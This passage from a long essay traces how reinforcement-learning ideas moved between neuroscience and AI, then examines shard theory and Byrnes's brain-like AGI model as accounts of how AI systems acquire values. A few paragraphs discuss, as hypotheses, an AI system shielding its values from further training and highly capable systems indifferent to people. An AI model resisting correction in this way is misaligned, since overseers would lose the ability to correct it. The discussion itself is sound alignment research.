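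These starting odds affect how much more evidence a new theory needs. Suppose it passes a test that a correct theory is five times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Passing would raise an 80% chance of being correct to about 95%, but would raise a 12.5% chance to only about 42%, leaving the theory still more likely wrong than right.

### Influence through people, and the weight of one success

Defenders of neuroscience can reply that counting algorithms misses most of the field's influence on AI. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscience has rarely provided a complete solution. In their view, it has more often raised questions about learning and intelligence and given engineers a first lead towards an answer. Klopf's influence on Sutton and Barto fits this description, since his conjecture about neurons led them to the literature on animal learning.

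This reply is plausible but hard to test, because we would have to know which questions AI researchers would have asked without neuroscience. The examples of Samuel and Witten suggest that they would sometimes have asked the same ones. This kind of influence also supports training people in both fields, as Zador and colleagues recommend, more than it supports any particular theory those people propose.

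The other reply is that successes differ greatly in size. Neural networks began as simplified models of neurons in the 1940s, and reinforcement learning later helped produce ChatGPT and AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players. If even one of these advances depended on the study of brains or behaviour, it could be worth more to AI than the cost of every failed project. This is a good argument for funding research with a low chance of success, but it does not make the next theory more likely to be true, because the size of a success does not change how often theories succeed.

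TD learning has survived decades of experiments on reward, and the commercial failure of a cortical vision program is weak evidence about whether a theory of reward is correct. An advocate of such a theory could reasonably exclude vision programs and chips when calculating a success rate. But they would then have to exclude convolutional networks too, leaving only the five exchanges in the table. Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and in only one of them did an idea move from animals to machines, as a brain-based theory of AI values requires.

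## The institutions that made the exchange possible

In the early 1990s, few people knew both the TD learning algorithm and the neuroscience of dopamine, and most of them came from a handful of research groups. Barto says in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with him and Sutton, that "the connection is really obvious when you see the data," but it was obvious only to people who already knew the algorithm.

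### Amherst and the Air Force

Klopf, the Air Force scientist who thought that neurons seek pleasure, persuaded his employer to fund a study of the idea at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Sutton found Klopf's work in the Stanford library while studying psychology there, and wrote to him. Klopf suggested that he apply to the Amherst program.

Barto describes the project in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM. Michael Arbib, one of the three professors in charge, had founded a Center for Systems Neuroscience where engineers and computer scientists worked alongside neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, which was rare in the 1970s. Nico Spinelli, another of the three, was a physician and neurophysiologist. The professors left the junior researchers almost entirely alone. Barto did no teaching for five years and felt no pressure to publish.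 The Air Force wanted annual reports and a final report, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the group later, also asked for reports rather than devices or patents. Fourteen years after the project began, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) still acknowledged grants to Barto from both agencies.

This long, undemanding funding gave the group time to compare Klopf's theory with decades of work in psychology and AI, and to discard the parts that failed. The 1981 model of conditioning and the 1983 critic came out of that comparison. Other researchers rarely cited the work for years, so a funder who judged it by citations might have stopped paying.

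The case for public funding comes largely from people with an interest in it. Barto was writing for a series on federal support for research, and NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* presents the story as an argument for "sustained federal investment". Neither account includes the open-ended grants that failed. Barto's narrower claim, that only a funder of basic research would have supported this project, is easier to accept. The project was not aimed at a product, and the theory it examined was outside the mainstream of both neuroscience and AI.

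### The Salk Institute and NIPS

Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California mixed the fields differently, by giving mathematically trained people a problem about the brain. Montague calls it an "oddball lab", supported by Howard Hughes money rather than ordinary grants. Montague was an applied mathematician who had taken a neurobiology course at Woods Hole. Dayan had studied mathematics at Cambridge and then, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Peter Dayan FRS*, took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Edinburgh.

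Dayan brought knowledge of Q-learning, a relative of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. He had been working with its inventor, Christopher Watkins, on a proof that these values become correct. So when the two newcomers took up their assignment to study the brainstem's widely branching neurons, they already had a possible explanation that a biologist would probably not have considered. They still needed recordings, which came from Schultz in Switzerland.

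They also needed somewhere to publish. The conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS, began in 1987 and attracted both engineers and neuroscientists. Its proceedings included the group's 1993 learning rule, a model of decision making in bees, and a model of how birds learn their songs. Publishing in a neuroscience journal took longer. Montague said in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013) that the 1996 paper on the monkey recordings was rejected seven times. Journals reject papers for many reasons, but the audience at NIPS at least knew the mathematics.

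The paper's mixed origins helped it spread. In Montague's view, computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists all had some reason to care about a model that drew on all their fields. Brain scanning then let researchers test the model in healthy people.

### The Gatsby Unit and RLDM

In 1998 Dayan helped found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), with money from a charitable foundation. The unit trains students in machine learning and theoretical neuroscience together. Daw and Niv were working there with Dayan when the three published their 2005 theory of habits and planning.

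Daw and Dayan worked on the two-step experiment of 2011 with Ray Dolan, who ran UCL's brain-imaging centre. The Royal Society describes Dayan as building models into the design of experiments as well as their analysis, and the two-step task is a good example. It includes rare transitions because the two kinds of learner respond to them differently, and an experimenter who consulted a modeller only after collecting the data would have had no reason to include them.

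The unit also had a less direct effect on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had a doctorate in neuroscience, met the AI researcher Shane Legg there, and in 2010 they co-founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

The Multi-disciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM) first met at Princeton in 2013. Its founders wanted people who study decisions in machines, animals and humans to attend the same talks. It accepts short abstracts, so researchers can present unfinished work. RLDM is harder to link to a particular discovery than the other institutions, because the dopamine theory and the two-step task both came before it. By 2013, enough people already worked across these fields to fill a conference.

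### DeepMind and the Harvard recordings

DeepMind hired neuroscientists and let them keep university affiliations. Matthew Botvinick, who had trained as a psychiatrist and spent 20 years in academia, joined in 2016. The Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D* also lists him as an honorary professor at the Gatsby Unit. Zeb Kurth-Nelson has a degree in computer science and a doctorate in neuroscience. The Max Planck UCL Centre's *Zeb Kurth-Nelson* lists him as an honorary fellow in computational psychiatry, and his publications there include a 2016 paper with Dolan and Dayan. The practice extends beyond London. Kim Stachenfeld holds posts at both DeepMind and Columbia University, according to The Transmitter's *Kim Stachenfeld*.

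The theory of the prefrontal cortex is one example of what this arrangement made possible. Jane Wang and Kurth-Nelson were listed first and second on both the 2016 paper that introduced DeepMind's meta-reinforcement learning network and the 2018 paper that proposed it as a model of the brain. Because they worked in both fields, they could apply the idea to the brain themselves.

DeepMind also needed animal data for its work on distributional reinforcement learning, and it got them through a chance acquaintance. Harvard Gazette's *Beyond Pavlov* (2020) reports that Naoshige Uchida encouraged his doctoral student Clara Starkweather to take a summer course in computational neuroscience at NYU Shanghai, where she met Botvinick. Botvinick's group later asked to test its theories on recordings she had already made in mice.

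Reusing recordings meant that nobody had to train and record from new animals, but also that nobody had designed the experiment to separate the distributional theory from its rivals. Starkweather said that experiments should ideally be designed to test a computational hypothesis. Uchida's laboratory has since done this, in its study of the striatum and in its search for the circuit that computes the TD error. The circuit study could easily have contradicted the theory. Uchida told Mesa that the result was "really unexpected", because the neurons his group stimulated are inhibitory, yet the dopamine neurons responded with a burst.

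Besides shared training and funding, the dopamine work had an experimental laboratory willing to keep testing an idea from AI for years.

### What was left by 2026

Barto co-directed a laboratory at Amherst until he retired in 2012, according to UMass Amherst's *Andrew G. Barto*. Dayan left London for a Max Planck institute in Germany in 2018. Botvinick is now at Anthropic, where he leads work on AI and the rule of law, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*. NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018, has grown into one of the largest AI conferences, and neuroscience is a small part of it.

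DeepMind's group still exists. Balcombe, writing on a science blog, names Kurth-Nelson and Kevin Miller as joint leaders of the Neuroscience Lab at Google DeepMind, and *ATLAS* (2026), a June paper on automating science, acknowledges the lab's support. Several of the works it cites use AI to discover models of human and animal behavior. AI serves in them as a tool for studying minds, whereas in the earlier exchanges it served as a theory of them.

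In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The neuroscience group now has less direct access to the founder who argued hardest for such work, though that doesn't mean the group will shrink.

Public money, which paid for the research at Amherst, has become less secure in the United States. Semafor reported in November 2025 that technology companies were hiring more neuroscientists as federal funding fell, and cited an estimate that the government had cut $323 million in neuroscience grants from the National Institutes of Health. Companies can offer neuroscientists computers and salaries that universities can't match, but they may be less willing than public funders to pay two people to spend five years on a theory that will probably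 be wrong.

Fellous and colleagues propose a remedy in the October 2026 draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of an NSF workshop of about 70 researchers and programme managers. They describe a "translation gap": neuroscientists often can't express their findings in a form that engineers can build, and engineers borrow loose metaphors from neuroscience instead of mechanisms. Their main recommendation is to place people in the other field for long enough to become competent in it:

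- doctoral students would take serious courses in both fields and work in laboratories outside their own
- postdoctoral researchers trained in AI would spend one to three years in a neuroscience laboratory, first applying AI tools to its data and later taking principles back to AI
- established researchers would visit a collaborator's laboratory for weeks or months

They want funders to support several laboratories working together and to place fellows in groups, because isolated newcomers rarely thrive. They also ask for shared data formats and affordable access to chip-making.

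The history gives some support to the training proposals. Montague and Dayan succeeded as a pair of newcomers with one assigned problem, much as the draft recommends. But many of the people making these proposals would benefit from the funding. A list of successful mixed laboratories is also weak evidence, as a list of successful ideas is, because nobody has counted the mixed laboratories that produced little. Data sharing deserves more emphasis than the draft gives it. With a searchable archive of recordings, DeepMind might have found the Harvard data without a summer course in Shanghai.

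### The setting of the newer theories

The brain-based theories of AI values developed in a very different setting. Pope and Turner introduced shard theory in 2022 in essays on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites. Byrnes also publishes there, mostly in long series of posts, and has had support from the Astera Institute, a private foundation. Such support gives a few researchers time to think, and critics can reply to an essay within hours, which helps expose gaps in its argument. But the discussion is poorly suited to finding out what neurons do, since hardly anyone in it has animals to record from.

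A theory published on a forum can still be true. Seven rejections did not make the dopamine paper wrong, and Klopf's ideas were at least as far from the mainstream in 1977 as Byrnes's are now. But Klopf had a sponsor who paid other people to examine his theory and report on its merits. They rejected some of it and turned the rest into testable algorithms. Byrnes and the shard theorists have had many readers, but no comparable group has spent years trying to separate the sound parts of their theories from the unsound ones.

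Researchers have done some testing on AI systems, where it is cheaper. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. They found that it pursued different goals in different contexts, and they could partly redirect it by altering the internal signals that tracked the cheese. The result fits shard theory, but they studied one small network that had already been trained, so it doesn't show that the theory can predict which goals a given course of training will produce.

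Many neuroscience laboratories study the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the brain's innate drives, but their aim is to understand topics such as hunger, fear or parenting. None appears to have announced an experiment designed to test his account against a rival.

The nearest thing to a plan is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault and colleagues published in November 2024. It reviews several ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including copying the robustness of the senses, training AI on brain data and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside networks. One proposal is to infer the brain's loss functions. A loss function is the quantity that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce. It does much the same job as a reward function, so the proposal is close to Byrnes's question. The research would help show what evolution has built into the brain's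 training signals, but not, by itself, what an animal or an AI system comes to care about as a result.

Publishing a roadmap also doesn't fund the work. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up single-purpose research organisations. One of these, E11 Bio, is working to make maps of the brain's wiring much cheaper. Such a map could show which innate circuits could influence dopamine neurons, and could provide evidence against a theory that requires a connection that isn't there. But Fellous and colleagues warn that researchers can't derive behaviour from a wiring map unless they combine it with physiology and modelling.

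Their research plan mentions values only once, where they suggest that robots may need internal goals like those of toddlers, who learn to avoid hot stoves and discover that hurting others has consequences. They put this 10 to 20 years away, and the plan has no milestone for predicting what goals such a robot would develop.

A direct test could start sooner. Researchers would write down what they expect an agent to pursue after training with a particular reward function, train it, and then separate the reward from the things that usually came with it. The same design would work in mice. The fellowships that Fellous and colleagues recommend are one way to staff that work, because somebody trained in AI would need a year or more in a laboratory that already records from the relevant circuits.

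## Two brain-based theories of how AI systems acquire values

Shard theory and Steven Byrnes's model of the brain start from similar assumptions. In both, the cortex begins life with very little built-in knowledge, and a small set of inborn circuits trains it, partly through reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory, concentrate on how a learner develops values from a few simple rewards. Byrnes focuses more on what the inborn circuits reward.

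### Shard theory and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first, which they take from Byrnes, is that genes set the overall layout of the cortex but leave its local connections more or less random, so the cortex must learn almost everything from scratch. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next. The third is that inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain supply rewards, which make the thoughts and actions that led to them more likely in similar situations.

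The first assumption limits what genes can do. All children form a concept of death, but not in the same neurons, so genes cannot wire a fear circuit directly to it. Engineers have a similar problem when they try to find the concept of a tree in a trained network. Pope and Turner conclude that genes cannot specify most human values directly. Inborn circuits can respond to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and values have to develop from those responses.

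Their main example, which they call speculative, is a baby who comes to like apple juice:

1. An inborn circuit produces a reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a pouch of juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens a simple habit of reaching for a pouch when she sees one in front of her.
2. She learns to keep track of things that are out of sight. One day she turns round, sees a pouch that was behind her, and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round as well as reaching.
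3. She learns to predict the results of her movements. Rewards now strengthen the habit of choosing movements that she expects to lead to juice, so she begins to plan.
4. Other rewards have meanwhile produced other habits, such as turning towards a friendly adult. When these favour a different action, they compete with the juice habits for control of what she does.

A shard, such as the baby's juice habits, is a group of influences on behaviour that grew out of similar rewards. Pope and Turner define a value as any influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, so even a weakness for doughnuts counts as one.

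They argue that the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the drink, and that those thoughts were about juice. The baby was not thinking about her sugar circuit, so the reward could not strengthen a desire to activate it. If she grows up with a strong juice shard, she should refuse an electrode that stimulates the circuit directly, because she can foresee that she would drink less juice. This applies Turner's point about reward and AI agents to people.

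The argument depends on the order in which a learner forms concepts. If the baby already looked forward to the sweet taste when she reached for the pouch, the reward could strengthen a desire for the taste. Pope and Turner accept that people also come to value pleasant experiences for their own sake. How much of a person's motivation takes this form depends on how the brain assigns credit for a reward, and they leave that open.

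Pope and Turner use the theory to explain familiar human behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, so the sight of a child activates the relevant shard most strongly. Similarly, a person may avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because other shards steer them away from seeing sweets, which would activate the sweets shard.

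These explanations are plausible, but the facts they explain were already known. Pope and Turner admit that they could not have predicted how many people would obey in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. They also mention an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons that seems to contradict their theory. They argue that the theory does rule some things out, such as tall sunflowers making people timid, because no past reward would have linked the two. But a determined theorist could probably invent a history of rewards that did, so the theory needs tests on learners whose actual reward history has been recorded.

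### Extending shards to AI

AI systems can supply such histories because engineers choose the rewards and can record them. In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) presents the theory as a research programme for predicting what any network trained by reinforcement learning will come to value. In these networks, the engineer's reward function takes the place of the inborn circuits.

Udell expects training to give simple agents many values, each aimed at something that tended to accompany reward. A random twitch that happened to come before one reward should not become a value, because it will not reliably come before others. Udell also mentions the rival views that an agent will pursue only one such thing or will always pursue reward itself.

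In more capable agents, shards could also affect which rewards the agent receives later. Udell gives the example of a student who turns down the best law school that accepted her because she fears it would strengthen a selfish side of her that she dislikes. An AI system might protect some of its values in the same way. Udell hopes that if training instils some concern for people alongside other aims, that concern will survive and influence what the system does as it becomes more capable, which would make even partial success in alignment very valuable.

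This hope requires several shards to exist and to reach a compromise, but the strongest could instead suppress the rest. Udell thought the theory as a whole would probably fail, and said it could not explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after making them and without any new punishment. Inborn reward circuits have no access to an adult's more mature understanding.

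### The objection from behaviour genetics

In October 2022 a professor of evolutionary psychology objected that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. He cited evidence on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to their genes. A 2015 review of twin studies found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and moral and religious values are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually makes much less difference than genes do.

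He also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it is about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He reasoned that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for values. Shard theory concerns how genes influence values, which they do partly by making reward circuits differ between people. Those circuits operate throughout life, so their influence can grow. Similarly, an untrained AI agent acts at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function during training.

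The reply answers the point about age well. It also means that twin studies cannot provide much support for shard theory, since the theory is compatible with a wide range of results. Twin studies also usually compare people within one culture, so they provide little evidence about values that everyone in that culture learns.

Pope also argued for learning from scratch based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, far too little to list the connections between the brain's tens of billions of neurons. But a genome could contain instructions for building circuits without listing every connection, just as a short computer program can draw an intricate pattern. The genome's limited size makes it likely that people learn most of the detail, but it does not show that the cortex starts without useful structure.

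Pope also cited Byrnes's account of how genes can influence learned concepts indirectly. That account fills a gap in shard theory, which explains little about how a simple inborn circuit could respond to something as abstract as an insult.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sets out his model in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. The parts that do form the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience.

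The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains rules that evolution built into each species. Byrnes compares them to the lines of tax software that attach a particular form for California residents. One rule might respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for finding food, slowing growth and reducing sensitivity to pain. A squirrel and a person may learn in broadly similar ways, but the squirrel's Steering Subsystem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward gaining status.

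Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird of prey. The visual cortex might learn to represent such shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, and therefore cannot connect those neurons to a circuit for running away. A separate, cruder visual system in the brainstem can have that connection from birth.

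According to *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe it contains specialised inborn modules. Shard theory and Byrnes's model both depend on who is right, and the dopamine experiments do not settle it. If Pinker is right, genes may be able to shape values in ways that both theories rule out.

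### How a learned concept can trigger an inborn reaction

The Steering Subsystem can detect a sweet taste, but not debt or popularity, which exist only as learned concepts in the cortex. Byrnes proposes that hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect such concepts to the Steering Subsystem. Each learns to predict a particular signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for a sweet taste or for crying.

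Suppose a hungry woman thinks about eating a bar of chocolate:

1. Her cortex produces the thought "I'm going to eat that chocolate".
2. The Thought Assessor for sweetness predicts a sweet taste soon, while the one for pain predicts nothing.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as her hunger, to produce an overall rating of the thought, which Byrnes calls its valence.
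4. If the rating is high, the thought persists and she reaches for the chocolate. If it is low, the thought fades and another replaces it.
5. What she then tastes corrects the predictors.

The predictors thus turn any thought into a fixed set of signals that inborn circuits can use. Byrnes says he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. His brainstem has no concept of kittens, but one of his Thought Assessors has learned to predict tears from such thoughts.

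One Thought Assessor, in the striatum, predicts the overall rating and serves as the critic in reinforcement learning. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, another post in the series, relates this kind of circuit to TD learning. When the Steering Subsystem has no better information, it uses the predictor's latest output as the training target for the previous moment, much as a TD learner does.

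The Steering Subsystem can also override the predicted rating. Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment in which rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time, and they approached the lever straight away, before tasting the water in that state. If they had relied only on a stored value for the lever, they should still have avoided it.

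In Byrnes's model, one predictor signals that salt is coming. The Steering Subsystem detects that the body lacks salt, so it replaces the bad rating with a good one. A model-based planner that took the body's needs into account could also produce this behaviour, so the result is stronger evidence against the simplest version of TD learning than for Byrnes's circuit.

### Laughter as a worked case

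Byrnes has applied the model to laughter in more detail than to most other reactions. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he starts from the old idea that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and signalling that they are only playing helps prevent a real fight. Dogs signal play by bowing, and rats by chirping at pitches too high for people to hear.

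He proposes that the Steering Subsystem triggers laughter when three conditions hold:

- there is some evidence of danger
- there is stronger evidence of safety
- the situation is social

Tickling meets all three conditions. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable part of the body, such as the neck, sets off a mild defensive reaction, but the touch comes from a trusted friend. People cannot tickle themselves because their own touch does not surprise them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety, and the person being tickled pushes the friend's hand away.

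Conversation can meet the conditions too. A woman who laughs while telling her husband that her company is badly run may be annoyed but not worried about her own job. Her annoyance supplies a little of the "danger". This could explain why so much laughter has little to do with jokes. In Robert Provine's studies of people in public places, only 10 to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh were even slightly funny.

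Byrnes expects critics to call the rule unfalsifiable because it is so flexible, and he concedes that the criticism would be fair. If someone didn't laugh when the conditions seemed to hold, he could reply that anger had suppressed the laugh, or that "danger" was only a rough name for the real signal.

His claim about anatomy is easier to test. He predicts that one group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem has connections that carry out the rule. Nobody has found such a group, and he thinks nobody has studied it yet.

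Some evidence links the hypothalamus to laughter. *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* (BrainFacts) reports that people with gelastic epilepsy, which causes fits of laughter, often have damage there, but others have damage at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes. *The Neural Basis of Laughter* (Bownds, 2026) summarises a review by Fausto Caruana and Sophie Scott that describes a network in the cingulate and temporal regions as the gateway for spontaneous laughter. These findings do not refute Byrnes, because the cortex might supply the evidence of danger and safety while a deeper circuit applies the rule. But they don't single out the hypothalamus or brainstem either.

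Researchers would probably have to look for the neurons in rats. The human hypothalamus is too small to study easily with brain scanners, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *understanding control instinctive behaviour*. Byrnes says his rule applies unchanged to rats, so silencing the right neurons should stop their play chirps without making them less alert to danger.

### Compassion and the wish to be liked

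Social feelings are harder for the model to explain than hunger, because an inborn circuit would somehow have to respond to another person's state of mind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised May 2026), Byrnes suggests how this could work.

Suppose a man sees his friend Zoe looking miserable. His brainstem detects a face and activates a signal that he is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off his cortex from information about his own body, so he associates any feeling the cortex represents at that moment with Zoe. A predictor that learned to recognise his own displeasure now responds to hers. The Steering Subsystem combines the two signals and treats the result as "somebody else is unhappy". If other circuits have marked Zoe as a friend, the thought gets a bad rating and he wants to help her, whereas it gets a good rating if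 they have marked her as an enemy.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It is especially active during eye contact, when people are usually thinking about each other. They therefore often feel another person's pleasure when it is about them, and learn to seek other people's approval.

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the article goes on, and he discusses these circuits near the end. An earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives examples only to illustrate the kind of mechanism researchers should look for. A more recent post, *Social drives 1*, still describes the neurons behind compassion and spite as hypothetical.

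His claim that social motives begin in the Steering Subsystem is somewhat better supported. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour, as well as aggression. He also argues that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Such a program therefore needs some reward, but the reward need not be social. An agent rewarded only with food might still learn to cooperate if cooperation brought food, although it would have less reason to care about its partners.

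### Which AI systems the model is about

Byrnes's conclusions concern "brain-like AGI", a future system that would learn and plan much as the brain does and would have an explicit reward function. He expects its designers to include a drive for curiosity, at least early in training, because the system would otherwise learn too little to become intelligent. He thinks they would not have to include social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well but seem to lack some of those instincts.

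Engineers could also add a drive that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance. He thinks that unless they figured out how human social instincts work and chose to include them, they would probably build a highly capable system that was indifferent to people.

He does not count today's language models as brain-like AGI, and calls them off-topic in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*. He thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, while a brain-like system would learn mainly through reinforcement and prediction. He warns against expecting a brain-like system to behave well because chatbots do. By the same reasoning, the success of his brain model would be little evidence about chatbots, unless reinforcement learning came to account for much more of their ability.

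### Marblestone on training signals, Millidge on language

Adam Marblestone has thought since 2016 that neuroscience has most to teach AI about training signals. In the Asterisk essay, he recalls proposing that year that evolution built many specific cost functions (also called loss functions) into the brain, and that different ones might train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs.

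Engineers, by contrast, often train networks with something as simple as the error in predicting the next word. Surveys of mouse brain cells indirectly support his proposal. They have found a greater variety of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex, as one would expect if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits. But this variety does not show which of these cells train the cortex or what they train it to do.

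Beren Millidge gives inborn signals a smaller role. Millidge, who helped develop the theory that different dopamine neurons give different weights to food and water, proposed in 2023 that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. A child hears adults call some things fair and others cruel, and builds a network of related ideas in the cortex. These ideas come to guide behaviour because the child associates them with simple rewards and imitates other people.

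On this view, a language model may learn many of the same concepts from human writing, and the main problem is getting it to act on them. Byrnes argues that most of the problem would remain even if the model learned these concepts, because a cortex without the Steering Subsystem could learn only how the world is and would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

Some sociopaths can discuss morality fluently but don't seem to care about it. This is some evidence for Byrnes's view, because they have the concepts without the usual motivation. It does not refute Millidge, who also thinks that concepts need a link to reward. Studying deaf children who had no access to sign language in their early years might be more informative. If they show ordinary compassion and a sense of fairness before they learn a language, then language cannot be the main source of those values.

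### What dopamine research supports

Both theories use the language of reward learning, but only some of their claims have support from the dopamine experiments.

| Theory | Claim | Support from dopamine research |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it | Strong: animals tend to repeat an action if a dopamine burst follows it |
| Shard theory | The reward strengthens a desire for juice more than a desire for the taste | None |
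| Shard theory | Shards compete, and can compromise with or protect themselves against one another | None |
| Byrnes's model | A predictor in the striatum estimates value and learns from its errors | Strong for one dopamine pathway in simple tasks |
| Byrnes's model | Many other predictors learn from error signals of their own | Indirect: some dopamine neurons respond to threats, and dopamine can follow errors in predicting neutral cues |
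| Byrnes's model | Inborn circuits turn these predictions into laughter, compassion and other reactions | None |

Shard theory depends less on this research than its vocabulary suggests. Pope and Turner take no position on which form of reinforcement learning the brain uses, so the match between dopamine and TD errors gives their argument little support, and the argument would be unaffected if the match were wrong. The rat experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts linked events without giving them value may even be a problem for their argument.

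Byrnes makes more specific use of dopamine. In a 2021 post about phasic dopamine, he proposed that some dopamine signals train particular reactions. After a blow to the head, for example, a signal might train one circuit to make the person flinch earlier next time. In January 2023 he added a warning that the post contained important errors. He later wrote that practically everything in it about neuroanatomy was "at least partly wrong and sometimes very wrong", and that he could not remember why he had believed its account of how the brain computes prediction errors.

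He still stands by the post's broader arguments, such as why a brain would benefit from several training signals. His openness about the errors makes his work easier to assess. But if he could replace so much of the anatomy and keep the main idea, little of the evidence for that idea came from the anatomy. The current version deserves more confidence only where someone has tested the specific connections it proposes.

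### Predictions that could fail

Several findings would count against one theory or the other:

- Shard theory would be in trouble if agents trained in varied situations usually ended up with a single goal that they pursued in the same way everywhere.
- It would also be in trouble if agents that had learned to seek an object readily gave it up once they discovered how to trigger the reward directly.
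- Byrnes's account of laughter would fail if researchers mapped the relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem in rats and found no neurons that combined signals of danger, safety and company.
- His account of social instincts implies that they respond directly only to what another person seems to feel. An inborn reaction to what somebody else sees or believes, regardless of their feelings, would contradict it.
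- Both theories would suffer if animals had inborn reactions to abstract concepts that no simple sensory signal could pick out.

The theories also seem to disagree about early training. In shard theory, an agent can preserve values it formed early, as Udell's law student does by avoiding experiences that would change hers. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning after its release, until its habits of thought depend on its reward function and the real world and hardly at all on its "childhood". To compare the two theories, researchers could give two agents the same reward function but different early experiences, then move both to the same new environment and let them keep learning. Byrnes's view implies that the agents would come to want much the same things. Under shard theory, their values could stay different, provided the agents had learned to plan well enough to avoid the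 rewards that would change those values.

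## Why a shared learning rule does not fix which values form

The formula for the TD error includes a reward term, r, and works the same way whatever the reward is for. The reward could come from juice, a compliment or points in a game. A brain and an AI system could therefore both follow Sutton and Barto's rule exactly and still end up caring about different things.

The dopamine findings mostly concern how animals learn from reward. What an agent comes to want also depends on what counts as reward for it and on what it has experienced, so the findings alone are not enough to forecast an AI's values.

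### Two robots with different rewards

Two hypothetical robots are in identical gardens, where the left path leads to an apple tree and the right path to a pond. Both use TD learning with a learning rate of 0.5, start with all values at 0, and walk the same paths in the same order. Robot A's reward function gives 1 for reaching apples and 0 for reaching water, and Robot B's does the reverse.

| Visits to each path | Robot A: left | Robot A: right | Robot B: left | Robot B: right |
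|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

When the robots are free to choose, A goes left and B goes right. An engineer who knew only that both robots compute TD errors could not have predicted this, however good the evidence for TD learning was.

### Finches that practise without food

Dopamine errors in animals sometimes concern something other than food or drink. A young male zebra finch, for example, memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, and then practises it for about two months without being fed for singing well.

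*Dopamine for performance evaluation* (Gadagkar, 2025) reviews experiments on how songbirds improve their song. In 2016 Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and their colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons that send fibres to Area X, the part of the bird's striatum involved in singing. They chose one syllable of each adult bird's song and, half the time he sang it, played a 50-millisecond snippet of a different syllable over it, so that he heard what sounded like his own mistake. The neurons' firing fell after a distorted syllable and rose after an undistorted one, even though the undistorted syllable was his normal song.

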